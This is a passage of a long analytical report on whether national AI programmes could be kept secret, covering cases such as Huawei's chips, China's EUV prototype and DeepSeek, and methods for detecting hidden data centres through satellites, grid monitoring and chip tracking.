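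These rankings are a poor guide to AI. LineShine came only fourth on a test that more closely resembles AI work. Based on the specifications in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), it is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, or roughly 0.1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of its peak, it would need almost nine months to perform 10^26 operations. Most American cloud companies also do not submit their AI machines to the TOP500. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, LineShine would not make the top five. A country that disappears from the TOP500 is therefore not necessarily hiding an AI programme, and the country that leads it may not have a strong one.

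### The chip in Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor from the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which first appeared in phones in 2018. The United States had spent years trying to stop Huawei and SMIC, the company that manufactured the processor, from making chips this advanced.

Huawei's specifications for its new phone advertised satellite calls but gave no information about the processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The omission concealed very little. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work, had a phone in its Ottawa offices less than a week after it went on sale, according to the firm's *Huawei Strikes Back*, and its engineers recognised features of SMIC's manufacturing process on the chip. Huawei probably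 wanted people to find out, since it launched the phone during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary, and Chinese state media celebrated it as proof that sanctions had failed.

SMIC had not advertised its 7-nanometre process much. TechInsights had already found the technology in a bitcoin-mining machine, as its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* dates SMIC's first sales of 7-nanometre chips to July 2022 at the latest and possibly July 2021. Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, wrote that TechInsights could not know why SMIC had not advertised the process more, but expected SMIC's output to be very limited.

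American officials therefore had more than a year's warning that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips. In July 2023 research firms also told Reuters that Huawei planned to return to 5G phones that year with SMIC's help. Most outsiders did not foresee how quickly SMIC would learn to make a complicated phone processor in large numbers. After the launch, the US national security adviser said the government would seek "more information" about the chip, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*.

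SMIC gained time mainly from badly written American rules. From December 2020, officials were supposed to refuse exports of equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips. But nearly all equipment that makes advanced chips can also make older ones, so the restriction covered very little. Reuters found that the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Officials already knew they wanted to block 7-nanometre chips, though they might have closed the loophole sooner if SMIC had publicised its progress.

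SMIC still trailed its competitors despite any time it gained. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that export controls had left SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres. It estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

### A secret machine in Shenzhen

Making more advanced chips in large numbers normally requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that China had built its own working prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen.

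This project was truly secret. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names, and one recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. They could not tell outsiders what they were building or even that they worked there. Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers across the country and kept its teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work.

The Chinese government had been open about its ambition to make advanced chips without foreign help, and outsiders could find evidence of the effort. A research group under a former ASML specialist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Auction websites listed old ASML equipment. This evidence showed that China was working on EUV, but not that it had a machine producing EUV light.

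The team finished the prototype in early 2025. In April ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right, because the machine had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it that December. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to chips that customers could buy. Nearly everything known about the Chinese machine comes from a few anonymous people, though patents and job advertisements support parts of their account.

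In July 2026 Potkin's Reuters report, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified a related programme at Aishengna, a state-owned company that had begun producing an older type of lithography machine. Its owners had founded it in August 2023 with about $1 billion in capital. It had no website and had published nothing about its operations, but corporate records gave its owners and address. The news site The Information had reported the programme a day earlier without naming the company, and ASML's shares fell 8%.

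### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek had hidden very little about the methods behind R1, the model that surprised American officials in January 2025. It had been publishing models and technical papers for more than a year. In November 2024 it let the public try an early version of its reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In late December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a long paper that put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million.

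DeepSeek did not publish its total spending or a full account of its chips. The $5.6 million figure excluded research and earlier experiments, so outsiders could not tell how much the whole programme had cost. These gaps don't explain why the model's ability came as a shock, since anyone could have tested V3 in December.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted in Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers, judged that American intelligence agencies had apparently not gone beyond "initial research" to provide a warning. It inferred this from senior officials' remarks about being surprised. A warning may exist in classified files that those officials never read.

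Washington reacted quickly once it noticed DeepSeek. By 8 April, Gregory Allen of CSIS was testifying about the company to a congressional committee (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits DeepSeek with genuine breakthroughs but attributes its success partly to failures in how the United States had applied earlier export controls. DeepSeek had benefited from a few months in which officials underrated it, though it had done nothing to mislead them.

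### American money for secret chips

The best-known recent secret about AI in the US government concerned a shortage of advanced chips. In May 2026 the New York Times revealed that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, mainly to get these chips for intelligence agencies (full report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). Congress had not yet approved the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to buy computing power sooner.

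A sum of that size would not stand out in published budgets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the total request for national intelligence that fiscal year as $81.9 billion and puts almost all the details in a classified annex. The $9 billion is about 11% of that total, but only about 1% of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power.

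The officials who leaked the request said the agencies had fallen behind private companies. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because their classified networks lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Those networks run mostly on Amazon data centres that are separate from the commercial ones and take a long time to upgrade. A foreign government that assumed US intelligence agencies had better AI than the public would have overestimated them.

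Some other classified AI work is partly public. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements that let more companies work on its classified networks. The military's Maven system uses language models to help choose targets. All this work relies heavily on models that private companies trained.

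The shortage is some evidence against a secret government laboratory far ahead of the companies, since such a laboratory would need many of the same chips. It isn't conclusive, because a separate programme could have its own supply and the officials who spoke to the newspaper might not know about that programme. The White House would not discuss the shortage and dismissed the leak as "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

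### Is China becoming less open?

China has become more secretive about some advanced computing since 2019. It has kept its exascale machines off both the TOP500 and a ranking of its own supercomputers that Data Center Dynamics examined. By 2024, Chinese scientists had stopped taking part in the TOP500 forum, Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal. The lithography projects are even more secretive.

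Some evidence also points to greater openness. Huawei now publishes plans for its future AI chips, including a 2026 chip that is weaker than its current best. Chinese AI firms still release models that anyone can download. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) publicised LineShine's victory with a photograph of its chief designer accepting the award, and Jon Peddie Research (2026) had written about the machine before it appeared on the list. Researchers used LineShine for 14 submissions connected with that year's Gordon Bell prizes.

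China may have announced LineShine but hidden the Shenzhen prototype because of what a rival could do with the information. LineShine uses Chinese processors and does not need American AI chips, so announcing it exposes fewer obvious supplies for Washington to cut off. Dongarra's report describes LineShine's memory, network and software in detail but says that China did not disclose who made the processors or by what process. A manufacturer that still relied on foreign equipment would be a clear target for sanctions. The Shenzhen prototype depends on parts from old ASML machines and restricted Japanese components, which would explain why China hides it.

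This is an inference from a few cases, and there are other motives for publicity. Goodrich thinks China listed LineShine to persuade the world that export controls are useless, and hoped nobody would look at the details. Global Times also reasonably complains of American secrecy. It says US officials have warned foreign companies not to take part in Chinese supercomputing conferences. Such warnings would leave both countries knowing less about each other.

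### How long the secrets lasted

| Case | What outsiders did not know | How long | Who revealed it | Strategic room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | Measured speed | Seven months until the first report; no official result after more than five years | A Chinese insider and The Next Platform | Little, because sanctions continued |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre process | That SMIC could make such chips | Up to a year after the first sales | TechInsights | Perhaps some, but loose export rules helped more |
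| Huawei's phone chip | Its maker and process | About a week after the phone went on sale | TechInsights | Almost none |
| EUV prototype | That it existed and worked | Less than a year after completion; about six years into the wider effort | People who knew the project, through Reuters | Probably some time to hire staff and buy parts |
| DeepSeek's R1 | How good the firm had become | A few months at most | DeepSeek | A few months, without trying |
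| US request for AI chips | The shortage and the sum | Unknown, but the story broke before Congress approved the money | US officials, through the New York Times | None that is visible |

Insiders, reporters and one commercial laboratory made most of these discoveries public. Intelligence services may have known about some of them earlier and kept quiet, as the US Navy did when it tracked the *Yamato*.

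Selling a product ended secrecy fastest, because anyone could buy a Huawei phone and take it apart. The Shenzhen prototype stayed secret longer because nothing left the laboratory. Secrecy also mattered most for this project, since Western governments that knew about it in 2023 could have restricted sales of used lithography equipment or tried harder to stop ASML's former engineers from joining. But the prototype became known at least two years before it was due to make a working chip, so those governments still had time to restrict the parts it needed.

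## Can the sites, power and chips be hidden?

Outsiders can usually find an AI data centre that draws more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if its owner is not trying to hide it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings, and a determined state might manage to hide a site several times larger than ten megawatts. Few companies make AI chips, and analysts can trace most of them to an owner even without knowing which building they are in.

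### What a large site shows

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outside the buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its map of these sites. From above, the equipment looks like rows of rectangular boxes with fans on top. A line of backup diesel generators and a substation connecting the site to the grid also help to distinguish a data centre from a factory. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

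Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and roof, then install cooling units and substations. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres per pixel. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so journalists and small research groups can do work that once needed a spy satellite.

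A finished site changes less, but satellite images can still show signs that it is running. Builders began clearing land for Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to date when each building started running. In June 2025 coloured streaks on some of the fans showed that they were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked in front of another building. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100e.

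Huawei never hid the Horinger campus, and the estimate also relies on company statements and a reported figure for how full the racks are. The case is therefore evidence of how well outsiders can measure a Chinese site once they know about it, and less so of whether they would find an unannounced one.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI learns of sites from news stories, company announcements, social media, other databases and its own earlier research. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including two belonging to Amazon and Microsoft that they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

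Once they have found a site, the researchers estimate its power from its cooling equipment. They compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others to get the site's total power.

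Researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few sites offer such a good check. Where the researchers could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this comparison slightly overstates its accuracy. They expect about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors are larger when they misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled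 condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips. The researchers expect that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, about 1.8 times the power of the chips alone, and networking and other equipment add another 14%. Each H100 therefore accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of IT power could support about 69,000 of them.

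Outsiders seldom know which chips are inside a data centre, so they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent (H100e), because Huawei's chips are inefficient. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, uses about 0.85 kilowatts on Epoch AI's figures. A supply of 100 megawatts could therefore power about 48,000 H100e of Huawei's chips or 118,000 of the kind in Memphis. An observer who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could underestimate the programme's computing power by more than half.

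Coverage has improved quickly. In November 2025 the map included about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On 3 December 2026, when the map had 96 sites, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. The rest is mostly not hidden deliberately. Much of it is probably in data centres of under 100 megawatts, which the researchers have not yet looked for because they started with the largest. The 46% figure therefore does not measure how likely they would be to find a site that somebody wanted to hide.

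### When the photographs and the paperwork disagree

The FAS report compares satellite images of two data centres with what their owners had announced. One is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site, and an image from the day before showed that work had started. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations with bare ground to the east. The steel was only nearing completion that August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

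The other site is the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which the AI company xAI built before SpaceX acquired it. Images showed three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested roughly another 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed this. Counting the cooling units gave a much wider estimate for the whole site, from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

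Colossus also had more generating equipment than its permits suggested, so an analyst relying on them would have underestimated the power at the site. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

In both cases people already knew where to look. FAS concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. It also notes that two specialists in AI compute, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or their power use. The later work on cooling equipment shows that images can reveal power use, but they still reveal little about the chips.

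### How detection falls with size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how small an undeclared site can be before it no longer stands out. They considered four sizes. Their ratings for sites whose owners make no effort at concealment are:

| Size (H100e) | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aircraft | Electricity records |
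|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Do not work | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Do not work | Do not work | Do not work |

The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip. Other estimates are higher, mainly because they include more of the cooling and other equipment.

Larger sites are harder to hide mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but its cooling equipment is of a kind normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket,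 and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The ten-megawatt boundary comes from a single small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are very weak evidence of where detection fails, because a program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and ten megawatts, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on one analysis, and that more effort or secret methods might find smaller sites.

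The boundary also depends on how efficient the chips are. At ten megawatts of IT power, a site like Horinger would have under 5,000 H100e and one like Colossus 2 nearly 12,000. As chips become more efficient, the same power will support more compute.

Analysts who search for small sites also risk false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5,900 false alarms. There are far fewer sites above ten megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size existed worldwide in 2023, which is probably an undercount. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them very large. A foreign intelligence service could study that many sites one at a time.

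But if the owner is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at 10,000. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. One reason is that there are enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Another is that nobody outside government knows what intelligence agencies can find when they combine all their methods. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment needs more study. They are uncertain whether a site of this size could be hidden, and they have not shown that anyone could hide one for long.

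The evidence from nuclear cases is mixed. Western agencies found Fordow inside its mountain but could not tell what al-Kibar was from satellite images alone. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, and vibration is especially useful for underground sites. But someone has to place these sensors nearby, so they can only help confirm suspicions about a particular site.

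*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that seabed data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an AI agreement, though the risk is not zero.

### Searching through the electricity grid

Developers can split a training run among many small sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. Satellites would be unlikely to spot any one of these sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether electricity companies could find them instead, and is more optimistic about detecting small sites than Koopmanschap and Barten are.

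The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s. These use about 16 kilowatts in practice, and cooling adds about 60%, which makes 26 kilowatts at the meter. That is roughly what 20 American households use, so it would be obvious on a home's electricity bill. Many businesses use as much, but few use it so steadily. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

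A training site runs day and night, so its load factor (average power demand divided by peak demand) is close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. If the same share of them had such steady demand, about 7,000 would deserve a closer look as possible training sites. However, the sample does not represent the whole country, and a national model of buildings contained practically none with demand that steady.

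Electricity companies can also compare the power they send out with what their customers' meters record. If a line supplies 5,000 kilowatts to a district, the meters there add up to 4,900, and normal losses account for 70, the remaining 30 kilowatts are going somewhere unrecorded.

BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that some 4,000 such sites existed at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the smallest AI site. The utility compared readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. In California, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. The lawsuit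 suggests that the law may limit this kind of search before the technology does.

Meter readings cannot reveal a small AI site that shares a meter with a much larger business. Inspectors would have to visit, and Parshall calculates how many visits they would need. About 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity for a 16-chip site to go unnoticed in the total. A training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 130 such sites, but inspectors have to find only one of them to expose the run. If they visit a random share *f* of the possible places, their chance of missing every site is

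(1 − *f*)^130

If *f* is 2.3%, which means about 5,300 visits over two years, this is 5%. The US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, so this many visits is realistic. A smaller run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. For a run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, or about 40,000 on the least favourable assumptions. These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise an AI site when they enter one.

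The grid method suits a government looking for a hidden programme in its own territory, because it depends on honest readings from the electricity companies. A foreign state running a secret programme would be unlikely to share those readings. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. To find a rival state's programme, outsiders would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and tracking the supply of chips.

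### A run of 10^27 operations

Parshall also works out how large a single site would have to be to train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law, within two years. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the chips achieve 40% of this (their utilisation) and run without a break for 740 days, or about 6.39 × 10^7 seconds:

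10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 6.39 × 10^7) ≈ 19,800 chips

At one kilowatt per chip plus 60% for cooling, they would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

These assumptions favour the developer. If the chips ran at only 30% of their peak speed, the run would need about 26,000 of them and 42 megawatts. If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast, it would need nearly 40,000 chips and 63 megawatts.

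The two-year limit comes from the pace of progress. A very long training run makes little sense if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, will finish first. The longest run worth starting lasts roughly

1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of algorithms + growth of spending)

with each growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm per year. Parshall uses slow rates that might apply under a treaty, 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which give 740 days. At present rates the answer is about four and a half months. A developer that wanted to finish 10^27 operations in that time would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts. A race therefore makes a hidden run much more conspicuous, while a treaty that slowed everyone down would let a patient cheat use a smaller site.

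The two-year site would use 32 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites can detect a site whose owner isn't hiding it. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use so much power that 32 megawatts would be a modest share, and most of them report their energy use or output in some form. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 20,000 chips. The owner would have to avoid discovery during construction as well as the two years of training.

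### Counting the chips instead

Analysts can also use chip sales to estimate who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes how the group estimates total sales from the chip companies' results and divides them among buyers using financial reports, analysts' estimates and spending on equipment. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70%.

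Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e worldwide to a named company. The 20.2 million total is higher than the 16 million thought to be operating at the end of 2025, partly because it counts chips on delivery, which can be months before they start operating. Of the 4.5 million not traced to a company, about 1.1 million went to Chinese customers as a group and about 3.4 million to other buyers.

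Most of these buyers have nothing to hide. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, national projects outside the United States, research laboratories and ordinary businesses that want their own machines. CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would identify most of the remaining owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

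Epoch AI's figures do not show which country a chip is in. They count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so a laboratory's secret rentals would not appear.

### Chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have sold many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI compute was smuggled.

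The estimate combines two methods, one of which tracks chips as they leave legal channels. The researchers added up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of this. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. After adjusting for this and for undetected smuggling, the researchers arrived at a median of 530,000 H100e.

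The other method starts from the market inside China, where it is legal to sell these chips. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and some described orders of 200 or 300 chips. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the chips each sold in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. They then added chips that buyers imported without a dealer, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

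The two methods agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. The first also depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. The researchers used a median of 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the H100e in the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but two million at 10%.

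Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched shipping records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth only about $13.4 million. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Shipping records evidently reveal only a very small part of the smuggling that the national totals imply.

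### What untraced chips can prove

The number of chips unaccounted for limits the size of any hidden cluster. If factories have made 20.2 million H100e and analysts know what 19 million are doing, a hidden cluster can contain at most about 1.2 million. There may be no hidden cluster at all, since the missing chips could belong to hundreds of small firms, sit in warehouses or be an error in the sales estimates. Smuggled chips seem to be widely scattered, because many of the known orders were for a few hundred chips or fewer.

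Satellite images further limit how many chips could be hidden. A million H100s in one place would need about 1.6 gigawatts with cooling, more than any site on the map in December 2026. If no site above 10,000 H100e had escaped notice, a million untraced chips would have to be spread across at least a hundred sites. Satellite images and chip records complement each other, since the records contain little about where the chips are and the images show little of what is inside a building.

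The limit is only as accurate as the records it is based on. The ownership count does not include smuggled chips in China's total, so it must include many of them in the totals of the companies that first bought them. An analyst would have considered those chips accounted for when they were already in another country.

The limit is also weaker for China because it makes its own AI chips. Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's output from its published accounts and its suppliers. They have less information about Huawei's output, and the Chinese government could send some of Huawei's chips to a secret programme without any foreign company noticing. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, measured by the chips' specifications.

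Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If outsiders misjudged Huawei's output by a factor of two, the error would be small compared with the world's stock of AI compute, but the chips involved could still fill a large site. The main obstacle to producing more is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Nearly all of it comes from two South Korean firms and one American one. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

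Chinese chips still need buildings and electricity. One new building at Horinger will reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips, and satellites have photographed it under construction. Because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work, a Chinese site using them would be easier to see than an American site with equal compute. A programme using smuggled Nvidia chips would need less power, but it would depend on dealers and shippers whom foreign investigators are already watching.

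## Can the people be kept quiet?

Satellite images and chip records show how large an AI programme is, but very little about how good its models are. Outsiders can learn that from the people who work on it, through a spy, a defector, a whistleblower or an engineer who reveals too much at a conference. They can also study public evidence of what staff are doing, such as job advertisements, changes of employer and published papers, though sometimes the most useful clue is that staff have stopped publishing.

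### The missing physics papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. He found no new fission papers in the American journals. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

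Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history published days after Hiroshima, describes how American scientists came to withhold their nuclear research. In 1939 a group of physicists around Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, but the leading French nuclear physicist refused. In the spring of 1940 American scientists set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing. The scheme was voluntary, and the scientists cooperated completely.

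However, the silence began well before the Americans had a sizeable bomb project. By November 1941 they had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research, and decided to expand it that December. Many physicists had also stopped writing about fission because they had moved to other war work. Flyorov could tell from the journals that something was secret, but not how big it was.

Popular accounts exaggerate what Flyorov's letter to Stalin achieved. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether he ever saw the letter. Soviet intelligence already had better information, since a spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The Russian history *Участие в атомном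 проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013) dates the real start of Soviet work to the spring of 1943.

The spies probably mattered more than the letter. But Flyorov had reached the same conclusion with nothing more than access to scientific journals.

### Would the same reasoning work for AI?

Flyorov could draw a conclusion from silence because nuclear physicists normally published. Many AI laboratories now say little about their best methods, so silence is much weaker evidence of a secret project. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a research group has a secret project, and that 90% of groups with such a project would stop publishing. If only 5% of other groups go quiet, silence raises the chance to about 67%. If 60% of other groups go quiet, silence raises it to only about 14%.

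A change in publishing habits is still informative. DeepSeek has published detailed papers, so if it stopped while still hiring, outsiders would have reason to wonder why. Silence on one subject from a laboratory that still publishes on others would also be more revealing than general silence. But there may be an innocent explanation. Companies often start to guard their methods once their products sell, and a researcher who stops publishing may have moved to an employer with stricter rules.

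The Flyorov story is also well known. Liu Haoran's Chinese article *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅* retold it for Global Times as the slip that gave away the American bomb. A government that knows the story could keep its researchers publishing, so a steady flow of papers does not prove that a country has nothing to hide.

Knowing researchers personally can reveal more about their ability than reading their publications. According to the New York Review of Books, many Western officers and politicians in 1945 expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb. Many scientists knew better, because they had met Soviet physicists before the regime cut off most contact in 1937. *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence (Houghton, 2013), describes how the bomb forced intelligence officers to assess the ability of a country's scientists. For AI, the best judges may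 be people who have worked with the researchers, even if none of those researchers reveals a secret.

### A formula for secrets

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each person who knows a secret has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that one of them has exposed it by year *t* is

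1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

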